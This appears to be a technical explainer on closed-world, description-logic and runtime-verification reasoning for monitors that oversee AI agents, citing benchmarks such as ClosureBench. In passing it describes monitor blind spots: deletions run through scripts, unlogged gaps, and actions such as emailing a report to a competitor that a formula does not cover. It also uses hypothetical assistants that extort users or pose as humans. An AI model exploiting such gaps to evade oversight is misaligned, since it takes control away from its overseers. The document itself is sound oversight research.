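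Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built local closure into a planner for a software agent that ran commands on UNIX computers. The command "ls -a" lists all the files in a directory. After running it, the agent knows which files are there and also that there are no others. The planner keeps facts in one database and statements about completeness in another. When it needs to know whether an atom is true, it goes through these steps:

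1. If the atom is in the fact database, return the recorded value.
2. If it is not there, check whether a completeness statement covers it.
3. If one does, return false; otherwise, return unknown.

Golden and colleagues stress that the agent has run a command that returns complete information, so it is not assuming a closed world here. The planner used these statements to avoid pointless searches. If the agent already has Alaska Airlines' full list of flights, it doesn't need to ask travel agents whether the airline has a cheaper one.

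An agent can also lose complete knowledge. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, so its statement that it knows all the lengths is no longer true. The planner tracks such losses, but it assumes that nobody else changes the files unnoticed. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) later presented a method for drawing closed-world conclusions and updating them.

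A monitor can use the same three steps. Suppose a company sends all of an agent's tool calls through one gateway, which logs every call. The operator can then declare the record complete for tool calls. The operator does not declare it complete for the agent's intentions, because the detectors for those use activations and miss some cases. In one session, the log contains only a call to the email tool.

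| Question | In the record | Declared complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the email tool? | yes | yes | true |
| Did the agent call the delete tool? | no | yes | false |
| Did the agent intend to conceal something? | no | no | unknown |

A rule that requires both a call to the delete tool and an intention to conceal is false because the call is missing. The same rule for the email tool remains unknown, so the monitor needs a third verdict besides alarm and no alarm. If the monitor treated everything not established as true as false, both rules would be false.

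The declaration has to match what the gateway records, which is calls to the delete tool rather than all deletions. If the agent runs a script that deletes a file, the log contains a call to run the script but no call to the delete tool. An operator who had declared the log complete for "deletions" would wrongly conclude that the file was still there.

For gaps that concern only a few facts, Grant and Minker describe protected databases, a proposal by Minker and Perlis in which a marker on an atom prevents the system from assuming it false. The rules pass the protection on, so if "Susan is Steve's parent" is marked, so is every statement about Steve's ancestors that would follow from it. If the backup server was offline during one session, the operator could protect "backed up" for that session alone. Rule 2 from the earlier example would then not raise an alarm just because the backup was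 missing from the record, and it would work as before in all other sessions.

### Do language models follow a stated closure?

A logic program applies a completeness statement mechanically. Some monitors instead use a language model to read the record, and the model has to follow the completeness statement in its instructions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested how well six models do this.

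The benchmark has 320 short scenarios in eight areas, such as hospital access and procurement. In one, a rule permits a service to go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The record shows that Service F has passed its tests but contains nothing about approval. The model must judge the statement that Service F may go into production as "true", "false" or "unknown". Each scenario comes in three versions that differ only in how the instructions treat missing information. The correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under local closure, it is "false" if the instructions list the relevant predicate as complete and "unknown" if they do not.

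This makes 960 questions. In 192 scenarios the correct answer depends on the closure assumption, and the other 128 are controls, in which the record settles the answer under either assumption. The controls make overall accuracy misleading. A model that always answered "unknown" when information was missing would get 672 questions (70%) right without following the instructions about closure. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also report switch accuracy on the 192 scenarios, which counts a scenario only if the model answers all three versions correctly. The always-"unknown" model would score zero.

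| Average of three runs (%) | Overall accuracy | Switch accuracy | Local closure: correct answer "false" | Local closure: correct answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
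| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly every question correctly, which suggests that the questions were clear. Llama 4 Scout scored barely above the 70% that a model could get by ignoring the closure instructions. Under local closure, Scout and Mistral Small often went wrong both when the answer was "false" and when it was "unknown". Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models erred more consistently. They never answered "false" when the correct answer was "unknown", but they often answered "unknown" when the instructions had declared the predicate complete.

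In a monitor, that mistake would waste reviewers' time more than it would hide harm. Belardinelli and colleagues measured something similar by asking the models to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the record justified a denial, Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models instead asked for more information in 21% to 23% of cases, Mistral Small in 39% and Llama 4 Scout in 46%.

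When the models had to combine a complete source with a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash made the more dangerous mistake of treating a gap in an incomplete record as proof of absence. It did this in about 30% of the relevant cases, although it had made no such error in the basic test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium never made this mistake, but they failed to draw a negative conclusion from the complete source in 14% and 29% of cases, respectively.

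Some models also made mistakes when the instructions about completeness changed during a conversation. In 100 three-turn dialogues, the instructions first declared no predicates complete, then all of them, then only a smaller set. All six models almost always changed their answers when they should have. In half of the dialogues, the smaller set still covered the question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of those dialogues, Mistral Small in 79% and Mistral Medium in 33%.

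The benchmark included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and used scenarios generated from templates, so the error rates may not carry over to other models or to real logs. Its task was also easier than an operator's in one respect, because the instructions always stated which predicates were complete.

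## Description logic: leaving some terms open and closing others

Description logics are a family of formal languages that describe things by the sets they belong to and the relations between them. They let a user treat one term as complete and another as incomplete, which an operator needs to do when they log every tool call but can only estimate an agent's intentions. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) traces the first of these languages to the mid-1980s. Today they underlie OWL, a standard language for describing data on the web. By default they make the open-world assumption, under which a statement not known to be true may still be true. GAVEL and ActivationReasoning instead treat a concept they fail to detect as absent.

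### Names, axioms and models

Description logic uses three kinds of names. An individual name stands for one thing, such as a conversation. A concept name stands for a set of individuals, and a role name stands for a relation between pairs of them. The monitor's concept "making a threat" becomes Threat, the set of all conversations that contain a threat. Symbols combine the names into longer expressions:

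| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | everything in both C and D |
| C ⊔ D | everything in C, in D, or in both |
| ¬C | everything outside C |
| ∃r.C | everything with the relation r to at least one member of C |
| C ⊑ D | every member of C is a member of D |
| C ≡ D | C and D have the same members |

The TBox, or terminology, contains general statements about concepts, while the ABox contains facts about particular individuals. In an example from Krötzsch and colleagues, the TBox contains Mother ⊑ Parent and the ABox contains Mother(julia), which together imply that Julia is a parent.

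An interpretation is one complete way things could be. It has a domain of individuals and assigns one of them to each individual name, a set of them to each concept name and a set of pairs of them to each role name. The axiom C ⊑ D holds if the set for C is a subset of the set for D. A model is an interpretation in which every axiom in the TBox and every fact in the ABox holds. A statement follows from the TBox and ABox if it is true in all their models. If it is true in some models and false in others, its truth value is unknown.

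The domain may include individuals that nobody has named. A record can therefore state that Julia has at least three children and name only John without contradiction. Krötzsch and colleagues attribute a significant number of modeling errors to misunderstandings of this kind.

### One record under two readings

Suppose users complain about four conversations, and the operator records each one as an incident. Three are the dating-site assistant, the false charity and the debt collector from the first example. The fourth involves a moneylender's assistant, which threatened a customer and demanded payment. The TBox turns the two original rules into definitions:

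Extortion ≡ Threat ⊓ PaymentRequest

Impersonation ≡ PosingAsHuman ⊓ PersonalInfoRequest

Besides the four incidents, the ABox contains only what the detectors found:

- Dating site: PaymentRequest, PosingAsHuman
- False charity: PaymentRequest, PersonalInfoRequest
- Debt collector: PaymentRequest
- Moneylender: Threat, PaymentRequest

Lists of categories often end with a catch-all class, which contains every behavior that is in none of the n named categories:

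Other ≡ Behavior ⊓ ¬C₁ ⊓ … ⊓ ¬Cₙ

For these incidents, the definition is Other ≡ Incident ⊓ ¬Extortion ⊓ ¬Impersonation. The table compares the two readings of the record with what happened.

| Statement | Open world | Closed world | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moneylender's conversation is extortion | true | true | true |
| The debt collector's conversation is extortion | unknown | false | true |
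| The moneylender's conversation is in Other | false | false | false |
| The debt collector's conversation is in Other | unknown | true | false |
| The dating-site conversation is in Other | unknown | true | true |
| The false charity conversation is in Other | unknown | true | true |

The closed-world answers are worked out in levels, as with rules that contain NOT. The detected concepts come first, then the two categories, and finally Other.

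### What it takes to be in Other

Under the open-world reading, none of the four incidents can be placed in Other from the record, because membership requires proof that an incident is in neither category. In the false charity incident, the assistant identified itself as a chatbot, so the operator can record this as a fact and add an axiom that no conversation is in both SaysItIsChatbot and PosingAsHuman. Together, these imply that the assistant did not pose as a human, which rules out impersonation.

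Extortion is harder to rule out because the assistant did ask for payment, so the operator has to establish that it made no threat. The lack of a detection doesn't establish this, as the debt collector example shows. If a person reads the conversation and records ¬Threat for it, the incident then qualifies as Other.

With n categories, the operator has to rule out all n. Proving that one concept is absent rules out a category that requires several concepts together, but a category that accepts any of several concepts remains possible until all of them are proven absent. For GAVEL, the operator would have to rule out all nine rules, although proving that Create Content was absent would rule out both phishing and election propaganda.

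The closed-world reading has the opposite problem, because it puts every undetected case in Other. Two of the three incidents it places there do lack a category, but the third, the debt collector's, is ordinary extortion that the detector missed. Such misses can easily outnumber new behaviors. GAVEL's tax-scam rule has a 14% miss rate, so 1,000 tax scams would add 140 cases to Other, while 20 incidents of a new kind would add at most 20. If Other included all conversations instead of only incidents, it would also contain nearly every harmless one.

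### Declaring that nothing else exists

A covering axiom states that the named categories include everything:

Incident ⊑ Extortion ⊔ Impersonation

This makes Other empty by definition. Krötzsch and colleagues give the example "everybody is either male or female", written to apply to every individual in the domain. They point out that this is too coarse if the domain also contains computers.

In the false charity case, the covering axiom forces a wrong conclusion. Once a reviewer records that there was no threat, extortion is ruled out, so the incident must be impersonation. That by definition requires the assistant to have posed as a human, although nobody has evidence that it did. If the record also shows that the assistant identified itself as a chatbot, the ontology (the axioms and facts together) has no model.

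People used to databases may expect the missing category to produce an error message instead. Krötzsch and colleagues give the example of an axiom that every son is male and the fact that John is Julia's son. In description logic, it follows that John is male, whereas a database with the same requirement would report an error because nobody had entered his sex. Web developers can use the language SHACL for checks like the database's. Doing and Wisnesky explain that SHACL tests one data set instead of working out what follows in all models.

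The contradiction over the false charity is still useful because it shows the operator that either a recorded fact is wrong or the list of categories is incomplete. But it arose only because a user complained and a person ruled out both categories. Otherwise, the covering axiom would have hidden the gap.

### Closing a single term

The axioms so far leave every term open. A closed predicate is a concept or role whose recorded members are declared to be all there are. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018), in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, define this by discarding models. If A is a closed concept, the only models I that count are those in which

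Aᴵ = {a : A(a) is in the ABox}

The same condition applies to the pairs in a closed role. A statement is certain if it holds in all the remaining models. Open terms may still have unrecorded members in these models. As an application, Lutz and colleagues mention map databases such as OpenStreetMap, which have complete geographic data but incomplete annotations.

*Polynomial Rewritings from Expressive Description Logics with Closed Predicates* (Ahmetaj, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2019) shows how closing one term can change an answer. In its example, Alice is a bachelor's student. Every student attends some course, and bachelor's students cannot attend graduate courses. The record lists two courses, c1 and c2, and c2 is a graduate course. With all terms open, there is no certain answer to which course Alice attends, because she may attend one that is not on record. If Course is closed, c1 and c2 are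 the only courses, so she must attend c1.

If someone later adds a third course, c3, the answer becomes uncertain again. In ordinary description logic, a new fact cannot undo a conclusion, because it only removes models. But adding a member to a closed concept also admits models that the old list excluded, so an operator who closes a term has to recheck earlier conclusions whenever the list grows.

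Closure can also justify an alarm when some details are missing. Suppose an agent uploaded a file, but the log entry for the destination is corrupted. The TBox contains Upload ⊑ ∃sentTo.Server, so every upload went to some server. The record lists two servers, s1 and s2, both outside the company.

| Statement | Server open | Server closed |
|---|---|---|
| The file went to an external server | unknown | true |
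| The file went to s1 | unknown | unknown |
| The file went to s2 | unknown | unknown |

If Server is open, the file may have gone to an unlisted internal machine. Closing Server leaves only two possible destinations, both external, so the alarm is justified even though nobody can say which server received the file. A monitor that marked both destinations absent, as with the "removed" log entry, would miss that the file went to an external server.

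A closed list can also conflict with the rest of the record. For example, an operator might declare that the gateway's log lists every call to the delete tool. If the file server's records show a delete call that is missing from the log, no model satisfies both the declaration and the records, and the operator learns that the declaration was wrong. An axiom that mentions only closed terms works just like a database constraint.

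### When closing a term is expensive

Lutz and colleagues use data complexity to measure how much harder queries become to answer when some terms are closed. Data complexity is how the difficulty of answering a query grows with the size of the record while the axioms and the query stay fixed. They concentrate on two simple description logics, DL-Lite and EL, with queries for patterns such as "an upload that went to some external server". When all terms are open, a program can translate any such query in DL-Lite into an ordinary database query, and answering one in EL takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the record's size.

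Once some terms are closed, queries in either logic can become coNP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method can answer them all unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that it does. The difficulty comes from the number of ways to fill in missing facts. If 30 uploads have lost their destinations and each could have gone to either of two servers, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion. A simple query can be answered by checking each upload separately, but a more complicated one can link uploads, so their destinations may have to be considered together.

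The hardness proof uses such connections to encode a logic puzzle. In the upload example, each lost destination is a variable that is true if the file went to s1 and false if it went to s2. The record describes a list of clauses, each an OR of two plain and two negated variables, and the query is whether at least one clause is false. The answer is a certain yes exactly when no assignment makes all the clauses true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete.

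Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem stays within coNP even for ALCHI, a much more expressive description logic. So whenever an answer is not certain, there is a counterexample that a program can check in polynomial time.

For the version of DL-Lite they study, Lutz and colleagues also prove that, given a TBox and a choice of closed terms, either every query can be translated into a database query or at least one is coNP-complete. In EL, either every query can be answered in polynomial time or at least one is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time test determines which case applies, and the upload axiom with Server closed is a hard case, with at least one coNP-complete query. In the easy cases, closing the terms changes no answers unless the record contradicts the axioms. An operator who wants a guarantee of fast answers to every possible query therefore gains only a consistency check from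 closing terms.

An operator who knows which queries the monitor will run has better prospects. In DL-Lite, queries that contain no "some" can always be translated into database queries, provided no axiom places an open role inside a closed one. One such query is "which upload went to which server?" If s1 were the only server on record, closing Server would produce a definite answer, which the open-world reading would not, and the query could still be translated into a database query.

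Lutz and colleagues consider the case where roles as well as concepts may be closed. They show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide whether a given query can be answered in polynomial time. For a restricted class of queries, Ahmetaj and colleagues translate the query, the axioms and the closed terms into a logic program with negation, whose size is polynomial and does not depend on the record. Answering these queries is still coNP-complete in the worst case, but an operator can do it with existing logic-programming software.

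These results should matter little to a monitor like GAVEL, because each of its rules applies to one conversation at a time and uses no roles. With 23 concepts, a conversation has at most 2²³ possible profiles, about 8.4 million, however many conversations there are. The results become important when rules connect uploads, servers and users, and some of the connections are missing.

A weaker form of closure requires a list to be finite but not complete. *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics Extended Version* (Gogacz, Murlak and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a query holds in every model where one chosen concept has finitely many members. For the description logic it covers, this is no harder in the worst case than ordinary query answering. Finiteness is a realistic assumption about a company's servers, but it would not have settled where the upload went, because a finite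 list can still omit an internal server.

### Asking what is known

Closing Threat would imply that the debt collector's conversation contains no threats, which is false. The operator may only want to say that nobody has established a threat. MKNF, the logic of minimal knowledge and negation as failure, can express this with two modal operators. Slota and Leite (2010), in *Towards Closed World Reasoning in Dynamic Open Worlds (Extended Version)*, define them over a set of interpretations, each representing a situation that is still possible. K φ is true if φ holds in all of them, and **not** φ is true if φ fails in at least one.

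| Formula for the debt collector | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | there was a threat | varies between interpretations |
| K Threat | it is known that there was a threat | false |
| K ¬Threat | it is known that there was no threat | false |
| **not** Threat | it is not known that there was a threat | true |

The set has to be as large as the axioms and rules allow because, as *Unfounded Sets for Disjunctive Hybrid MKNF Knowledge Bases* (2021) explains, fewer facts count as known when the set is larger. Without this requirement, a set could leave out every situation that has no threat, and the threat would then count as known with no evidence for it.

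With these operators, the operator can replace Other by a class that makes a weaker claim:

K Incident(x) ∧ **not** Extortion(x) ∧ **not** Impersonation(x) → K Unclassified(x)

The rule puts the dating site, the false charity and the debt collector in Unclassified. The closed-world reading put the same three incidents in Other, but the debt collector is now in the right class, because the operator has not established which category its conversation belongs to. If a reviewer later records the threat, the rule stops applying to that conversation.

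Hybrid systems, which Motik and Rosati introduced in 2007, combine such rules with a description logic ontology. Gogacz and colleagues write that combining open-world description logic with closed-world rules leads to higher complexity or even undecidability, where no algorithm can answer every query. *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (2026) presents a version of these systems that uses a third truth value between true and false.

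### Terms outside the signature

The signature of an ontology is the set of individual, concept and role names that its statements may use. An interpretation assigns sets and relations only to these names. A monitor's vocabulary is the part of the signature that contains its concepts.

Suppose another user mistakenly complains about a real charity, and the record contains the same facts about it as about the false one. Swapping the two conversations in any model produces another model, because no axiom mentions either conversation by name. So any category that provably includes one charity also provably includes the other. Closing terms doesn't change this, since the swap leaves the closed lists unchanged. The MKNF operators don't change it either, because the rules apply to both conversations in the same way.

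The operator could add the name MisstatesRecipient to the signature. According to Krötzsch and colleagues, the intended meaning of a name has no influence on the formal semantics, so the name alone adds no information. Whether the assistant misstated who received the money would be "unknown" for every incident if the term were open, and "no" for every incident, including the false charity, if it were closed. The two charities would get different answers only after a detector or a reviewer supplied facts about where the money went.

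## Monitors that can answer "unknown"

In description logic, a statement is unknown if the record neither proves nor refutes it. A monitor can also be uncertain because the AI system is still running and what it does next may change the verdict. Many monitors from runtime verification, the study of how to check a system while it runs, can return "inconclusive" as well as true or false, and some also allow for gaps in the record.

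### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime verification usually treats a run as an endless sequence of states. At any moment the monitor has read only a finite beginning, or prefix, and it considers every way the run could continue. Its verdict on a property is:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the property
- false, if no continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

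Baader, Bauer and Lippmann (2009), in *Runtime Verification Using a Temporal Description Logic*, illustrate this with a television. Whenever the set receives a turn-off signal, it should be off at the next step and stay off until it receives a turn-on signal. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to AND, OR and NOT, the property is:

G(turn_off → X(off ∧ ((X off) U turn_on)))

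G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula "p U q" means that q holds now or later, and that p holds at every step before then.

Suppose the set is on and receives the turn-off signal. The verdict is inconclusive, because the set may or may not turn off. If it is still on at the next step, the verdict becomes false, since nothing later can undo the failure. The verdict can never become true, because after any prefix the set could receive another turn-off signal and stay on.

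Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a verdict of true or false is permanent. Every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one, so reading more of the run cannot bring back a possibility that the monitor has ruled out. The monitor is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and it makes one transition for each new step, so it doesn't need to reread the run.

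### Building a monitor for incomplete records

Most such monitors are designed on the assumption that the record of each step settles every relevant property. Baader and colleagues drop this assumption. Their formulas use description-logic axioms in place of yes-or-no variables, and the record of each step is an ABox, which may leave some of those axioms undecided.

For example, an operator might require that an agent not delete a report until the report has a copy on some backup server:

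¬Deleted(report) U (∃copyOn.BackupServer)(report)

The monitor for this formula takes four steps to build and run.

1. List the types. A type declares each axiom in the formula true or false without contradicting itself. Two axioms allow four combinations, all of them consistent here. An example in the 2009 paper has the axioms "a is in A", "every A is a B" and "a is not in B". These allow only seven types instead of eight, because the three axioms cannot all be true together.
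2. Build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. Both are Büchi automata, which read an endless sequence of types and accept it if they can pass through certain states infinitely often.
3. While the agent runs, keep track of every state that each automaton could be in. If the automaton for the negation can no longer accept any continuation, the verdict is true. If the automaton for the formula can no longer accept any, the verdict is false. Otherwise it is inconclusive.
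4. When a record is incomplete, follow every type that is compatible with it. A record that contains only "not deleted" is compatible with two types, one with a copy of the report and one without.

In the worst case, the 2009 construction produces a monitor whose number of states is triple-exponential in the formula's length n, growing roughly like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)). This happens when some terms are rigid, meaning that their members never change during a run. The automaton then has to store which types it has read, to check that the same members fit all of them. Without rigid terms, the growth is double-exponential.

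In *Runtime Verification Using a Temporal Description Logic Revisited* (2014), Baader and Lippmann reduced the worst case to double-exponential, with or without rigid terms. They also proved that no construction can do better in general, even for ordinary LTL. Their proof uses words of n letters, with two possible letters at each position. The monitor has to track which of the 2ⁿ words have occurred, so it needs a different state for every set of them. For n = 5, there are 32 words and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets. Typical formulas are short, and the monitors they built for several examples were much smaller than the worst case. For a fixed formula, the time per step does not grow with the length of the run.

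### One trace, two readings

Suppose the file server logs every deletion, and a separate backup system logs the copies. The backup log goes offline after step 1, and the agent deletes the report at step 3. The table compares a monitor that treats an unrecorded copy as absent with one that treats it as unknown.

| Step | In the record | Unrecorded copy read as absent | Unrecorded copy read as unknown |
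|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not deleted, no copy | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2 | not deleted | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 3 | deleted | false | inconclusive |

The verdicts diverge at step 3, where the closed-world monitor reports a permanent violation. The open-world monitor allows for the possibility that a copy may have appeared while the log was offline, in which case the agent would have complied.

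The open-world verdict is the same at all three steps, but for different reasons. At step 1 the record is complete, but the agent could still make a copy or delete the report. At step 2 the record has a gap and the future is still uncertain. At step 3 only the gap prevents a definite verdict, because a copy either existed in time or did not, and later events cannot change that.

An operator can tell these cases apart by filling in the gaps in the record in every possible way and noting the verdict for each. At step 1 the record has no gaps, and the verdict is inconclusive. At step 3 one completion gives true and the other gives false. Baader and colleagues define the overall verdict as true or false only if every completion gives that verdict. Their monitor outputs only the overall verdict, so an operator who wanted to know the reason would have to extend the monitor to report it. Waiting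 may settle the verdict at step 1, but at step 3 somebody has to find out what happened to the backup.

The backup log returns at step 4, but even this may not help, because each record covers only its own step. A copy that exists at step 4 may not have existed at step 3. Baader and Lippmann therefore let the operator supply background knowledge, which is true of every run. Two facts would be enough here: nobody removes copies from the backup servers, and nobody can copy the report after its deletion. If the log then shows a copy at step 4, that copy must have existed by step 3, and the verdict becomes true. If the log shows no copy, there never was one, and the verdict becomes false. Baader and Lippmann add a fourth output for records that contradict the background knowledge, such as a copy at step 1 and none at step 2. This output means that the background knowledge is wrong or a sensor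 is faulty.

Later observations can also reveal actions that nobody saw. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe robots that are forbidden to enter an occupied office. Two robots enter one through corridors without cameras, and a monitor that uses only the observed moves detects no violation. But if a camera later records a robot leaving an office it did not start in, a monitor that reconstructs unobserved actions can infer that the robot entered it. In their experiments, this reconstruction noticeably increased the number of violations detected.

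Real logs can have much larger gaps than the backup log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. One rule required an earlier approval for any destructive action. The logs contain no approvals, so every such action counted as unapproved, and the rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If the monitor treated missing approvals as unknown, these 36 false alarms would become inconclusive, but so would every correct alarm, because those also depend on a missing approval.

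### When "inconclusive" never ends

A property is monitorable if, after every prefix, at least one continuation leads to a verdict of true or false. This definition is common, though Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that the literature has several competing ones. Bollig's examples include "p holds at every step", which is monitorable because a single failure proves it false. "p holds infinitely often" is not monitorable. For example, if an agent must keep reporting to its supervisor forever, no finite record of its behavior can show whether it will.

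Checking monitorability before deployment would keep an operator from running a useless monitor. Baader and Lippmann prove that, for their temporal description logic, this check takes double-exponential time in the worst case. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee a conclusive verdict. With complete records, the backup formula is monitorable, but the verdict stays inconclusive forever if the agent never copies or deletes the report.

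The backup formula is no longer monitorable when records are incomplete. After step 3 of the trace, no later record can settle the verdict unless background knowledge connects that record to the earlier steps. Bollig's notes call a prefix "ugly" if every extension of it remains inconclusive.

Bollig treats a verdict as a statement about what an observer knows. The observer sees only some of the properties, and knows a statement if it is true in every possible run of the system that looks the same so far. Whether the observer can learn about a hidden error therefore depends on how the system behaves afterwards. In one of Bollig's examples, a visible signal always appears two steps after the error, so the observer finds out then. In another, the signal always comes eventually, but there is no limit on how long it can take. In a third, the error changes nothing visible, so the observer never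 finds out.

This reasoning needs a model of which runs are possible, and operators of AI agents seldom have a reliable one. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that anyone monitoring a language model always has only partial information, because the language model's full reasoning state is inaccessible. Without a model of the possible runs, the operator has to treat every sequence of states as possible. A concept that no log or detector covers then stays unknown forever, and so does every verdict that depends on it.

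Ferguson and colleagues study records that a faulty channel has altered. The channel may lose a step, change it, repeat it, or swap it with the next one. For example, messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. The researchers' logic has an operator D, read "determines". D A is true if the steps sent so far guarantee A whatever happens next. Other operators describe the channel's faults, so a formula can state that a message would still determine A after any of them.

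Which faults matter depends on the property. Repeating a step never changes the verdict on the backup formula, because the formula doesn't use "at the next step". But if the log lists the copying and the deletion as separate events and the two entries are swapped, the agent appears to have deleted the report before copying it, and the monitor reports a violation that never happened.

Losing a whole step can be worse than losing one fact. When the backup log went offline, the monitor could detect that it had no information about copies at step 2. If all of step 2 disappears, the monitor receives a shorter run with no visible gap. The method of Baader and colleagues handles missing facts within a step, but it assumes that all steps arrive in the right order.

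### What to do with an inconclusive verdict

When a monitor answers "unknown", the operator still needs a way to decide whether to let the agent continue. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that connects different monitors to an AI agent and leaves this decision to a separate policy. AgenticRV converts each monitor's verdict to "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". If there is no usable verdict, a fail-open policy lets the action proceed, and a fail-closed policy blocks it if the system can. The design also allows for pausing the agent, asking for approval, or escalating the case.

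Suppose the agent asks to delete the report while the backup log is offline. The operator has three main choices:

| Policy | If a copy exists | If no copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | the deletion proceeds, as it should | the report is lost |
| Block and raise an alarm | false alarm | the report is safe |
| Defer until someone checks | a delay | the report is safe, after a delay |

Deferring seems best here because a delay does little harm and a lost report may be irreplaceable. It would seem a worse choice for an action that is urgent and easy to reverse.

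One policy for every inconclusive verdict would not work. The verdict on the backup formula is already inconclusive at step 1, so blocking on "inconclusive" would stop the agent before it had done anything. The operator should instead check whether the requested action would break the rule under at least one way of filling in the record. Deleting the report might break the rule, but reading it would not. Ferrando's gate similarly checks whether the completed actions together with the requested one would still be safe.

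To prevent harm, the system has to hold the action until the verdict arrives. AgenticRV distinguishes requests it can hold from events it only observes, for which even a fail-closed policy acts too late. Ferrando also warns about permanent verdicts. Suppose a monitor's formula forbids any attempt to delete a file without approval. After one blocked attempt, the verdict stays false, so a policy that blocks on "false" will also reject later requests that have approval. Resetting the monitor after each rejection could erase approvals it still needs. Ferrando instead proposes a gate that checks each new request against the relevant history, while a separate monitor keeps the violation on record.

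How many deferred cases people have to check depends on how often the record has gaps. If agents delete 2,000 files a day and the backup log is offline for 1% of the deletions, people have to check about 20 cases. If nothing logs copies at all, the formula returns "unknown" every time, and people have to check all 2,000. Failing closed has the same weakness. As Ferrando notes, rejecting every ambiguous request can block unsafe actions, but it may also reject safe ones, and it does not recover the missing information.

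Some researchers replace "inconclusive" with a graded answer. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) presents a method that gives a prediction and a confidence score for properties that no finite prefix can settle. The method guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then keeps growing. This can help when the uncertainty is about the future, but it does not recover facts that were never logged.

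*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor with four verdicts, including a weaker form of "false". The paper compares it with MonPoly, an existing tool with only two verdicts, on 18 simulated medical evacuations. In one case, MonPoly reported a definite violation where the four-verdict monitor gave the weaker verdict. An operator could send cases with the weaker verdict to a reviewer and automatically block only definite violations.

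### Behaviors that the formula does not mention

Suppose all the logs work, and the agent copies the report to a backup server at step 2. The verdict on the backup formula becomes true. At step 3 the agent emails the report to a competitor. The verdict is still true and will stay true, because the formula refers only to deletion and copies.

Adding the email to the record does not change the monitor's answer, either to a violation or to "unknown". Baader and Lippmann prove in a lemma that if two runs agree at every step on the axioms in a formula, the formula is true of both or false of both. A run with the email and a run without it can agree at every step on both axioms of the backup formula.

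The robot monitor of Criado and Such has the same limit. It makes the open-world assumption for facts, but it treats everything that no rule forbids or requires as permitted. If no rule covered blocking a fire exit, the monitor would not flag a robot that blocked one, no matter how many cameras the building had.

The false charity and a real one had the same profile, so no rule could separate them. Ferrando proves more generally that if two runs give a monitor the same observations but require different answers, no monitor limited to those observations can be right about both. This holds whether the monitor lacks a fact or a concept. If it lacks a fact, the formula still specifies what to look for, so the monitor can answer "unknown", but if it lacks a concept, someone outside the monitor has to notice that the two charities require different answers.

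The number of inconclusive verdicts is a poor measure of how much a monitor misses. A monitor with two well-recorded concepts may never give an inconclusive verdict about the present, even if much harm falls outside those concepts.

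## Testing whether the vocabulary is complete

An operator who has labeled some conversations as harmful or harmless can use them to measure what a vocabulary misses. This works because, as in the false charity example, no rule can separate two cases with the same concept profile. A rule combines concepts with NOT, AND and OR, so its value depends only on the values of those concepts, and it gives both cases the same verdict.

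### The fewest errors any rules can make

Suppose ten labeled cases share a profile, six of them harmful and four harmless. The monitor must raise an alarm for all ten or for none. An alarm is wrong for the four harmless cases and silence is wrong for the six harmful ones, so any set of rules makes at least four errors. If profile p has hₚ harmful and bₚ harmless cases, and there are N cases in total, then

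least error rate = (1/N) × Σₚ min(hₚ, bₚ)

The operator can always reach this minimum by writing one rule for each profile with more harmful than harmless cases. Each rule lists every concept in the vocabulary, with NOT before those absent from the profile. The table applies the formula to 100 invented conversations and the four-concept vocabulary from the first example.

| Concepts present | Harmful | Harmless | Better verdict | Errors |
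|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, personal information | 6 | 4 | alarm | 4 |
| Threat, payment | 9 | 1 | alarm | 1 |
| Payment | 3 | 27 | no alarm | 3 |
| None | 0 | 50 | no alarm | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | | 8 |

The lowest error rate that any rules could achieve with this vocabulary is 8%. The two original rules, for extortion and impersonation, make ten errors. They raise no alarm for the first profile, so they miss its six harmful cases, while an alarm would wrongly flag only its four harmless ones. Better rules could therefore remove two errors, but the other eight will remain until the operator changes the vocabulary, a detector or a label.

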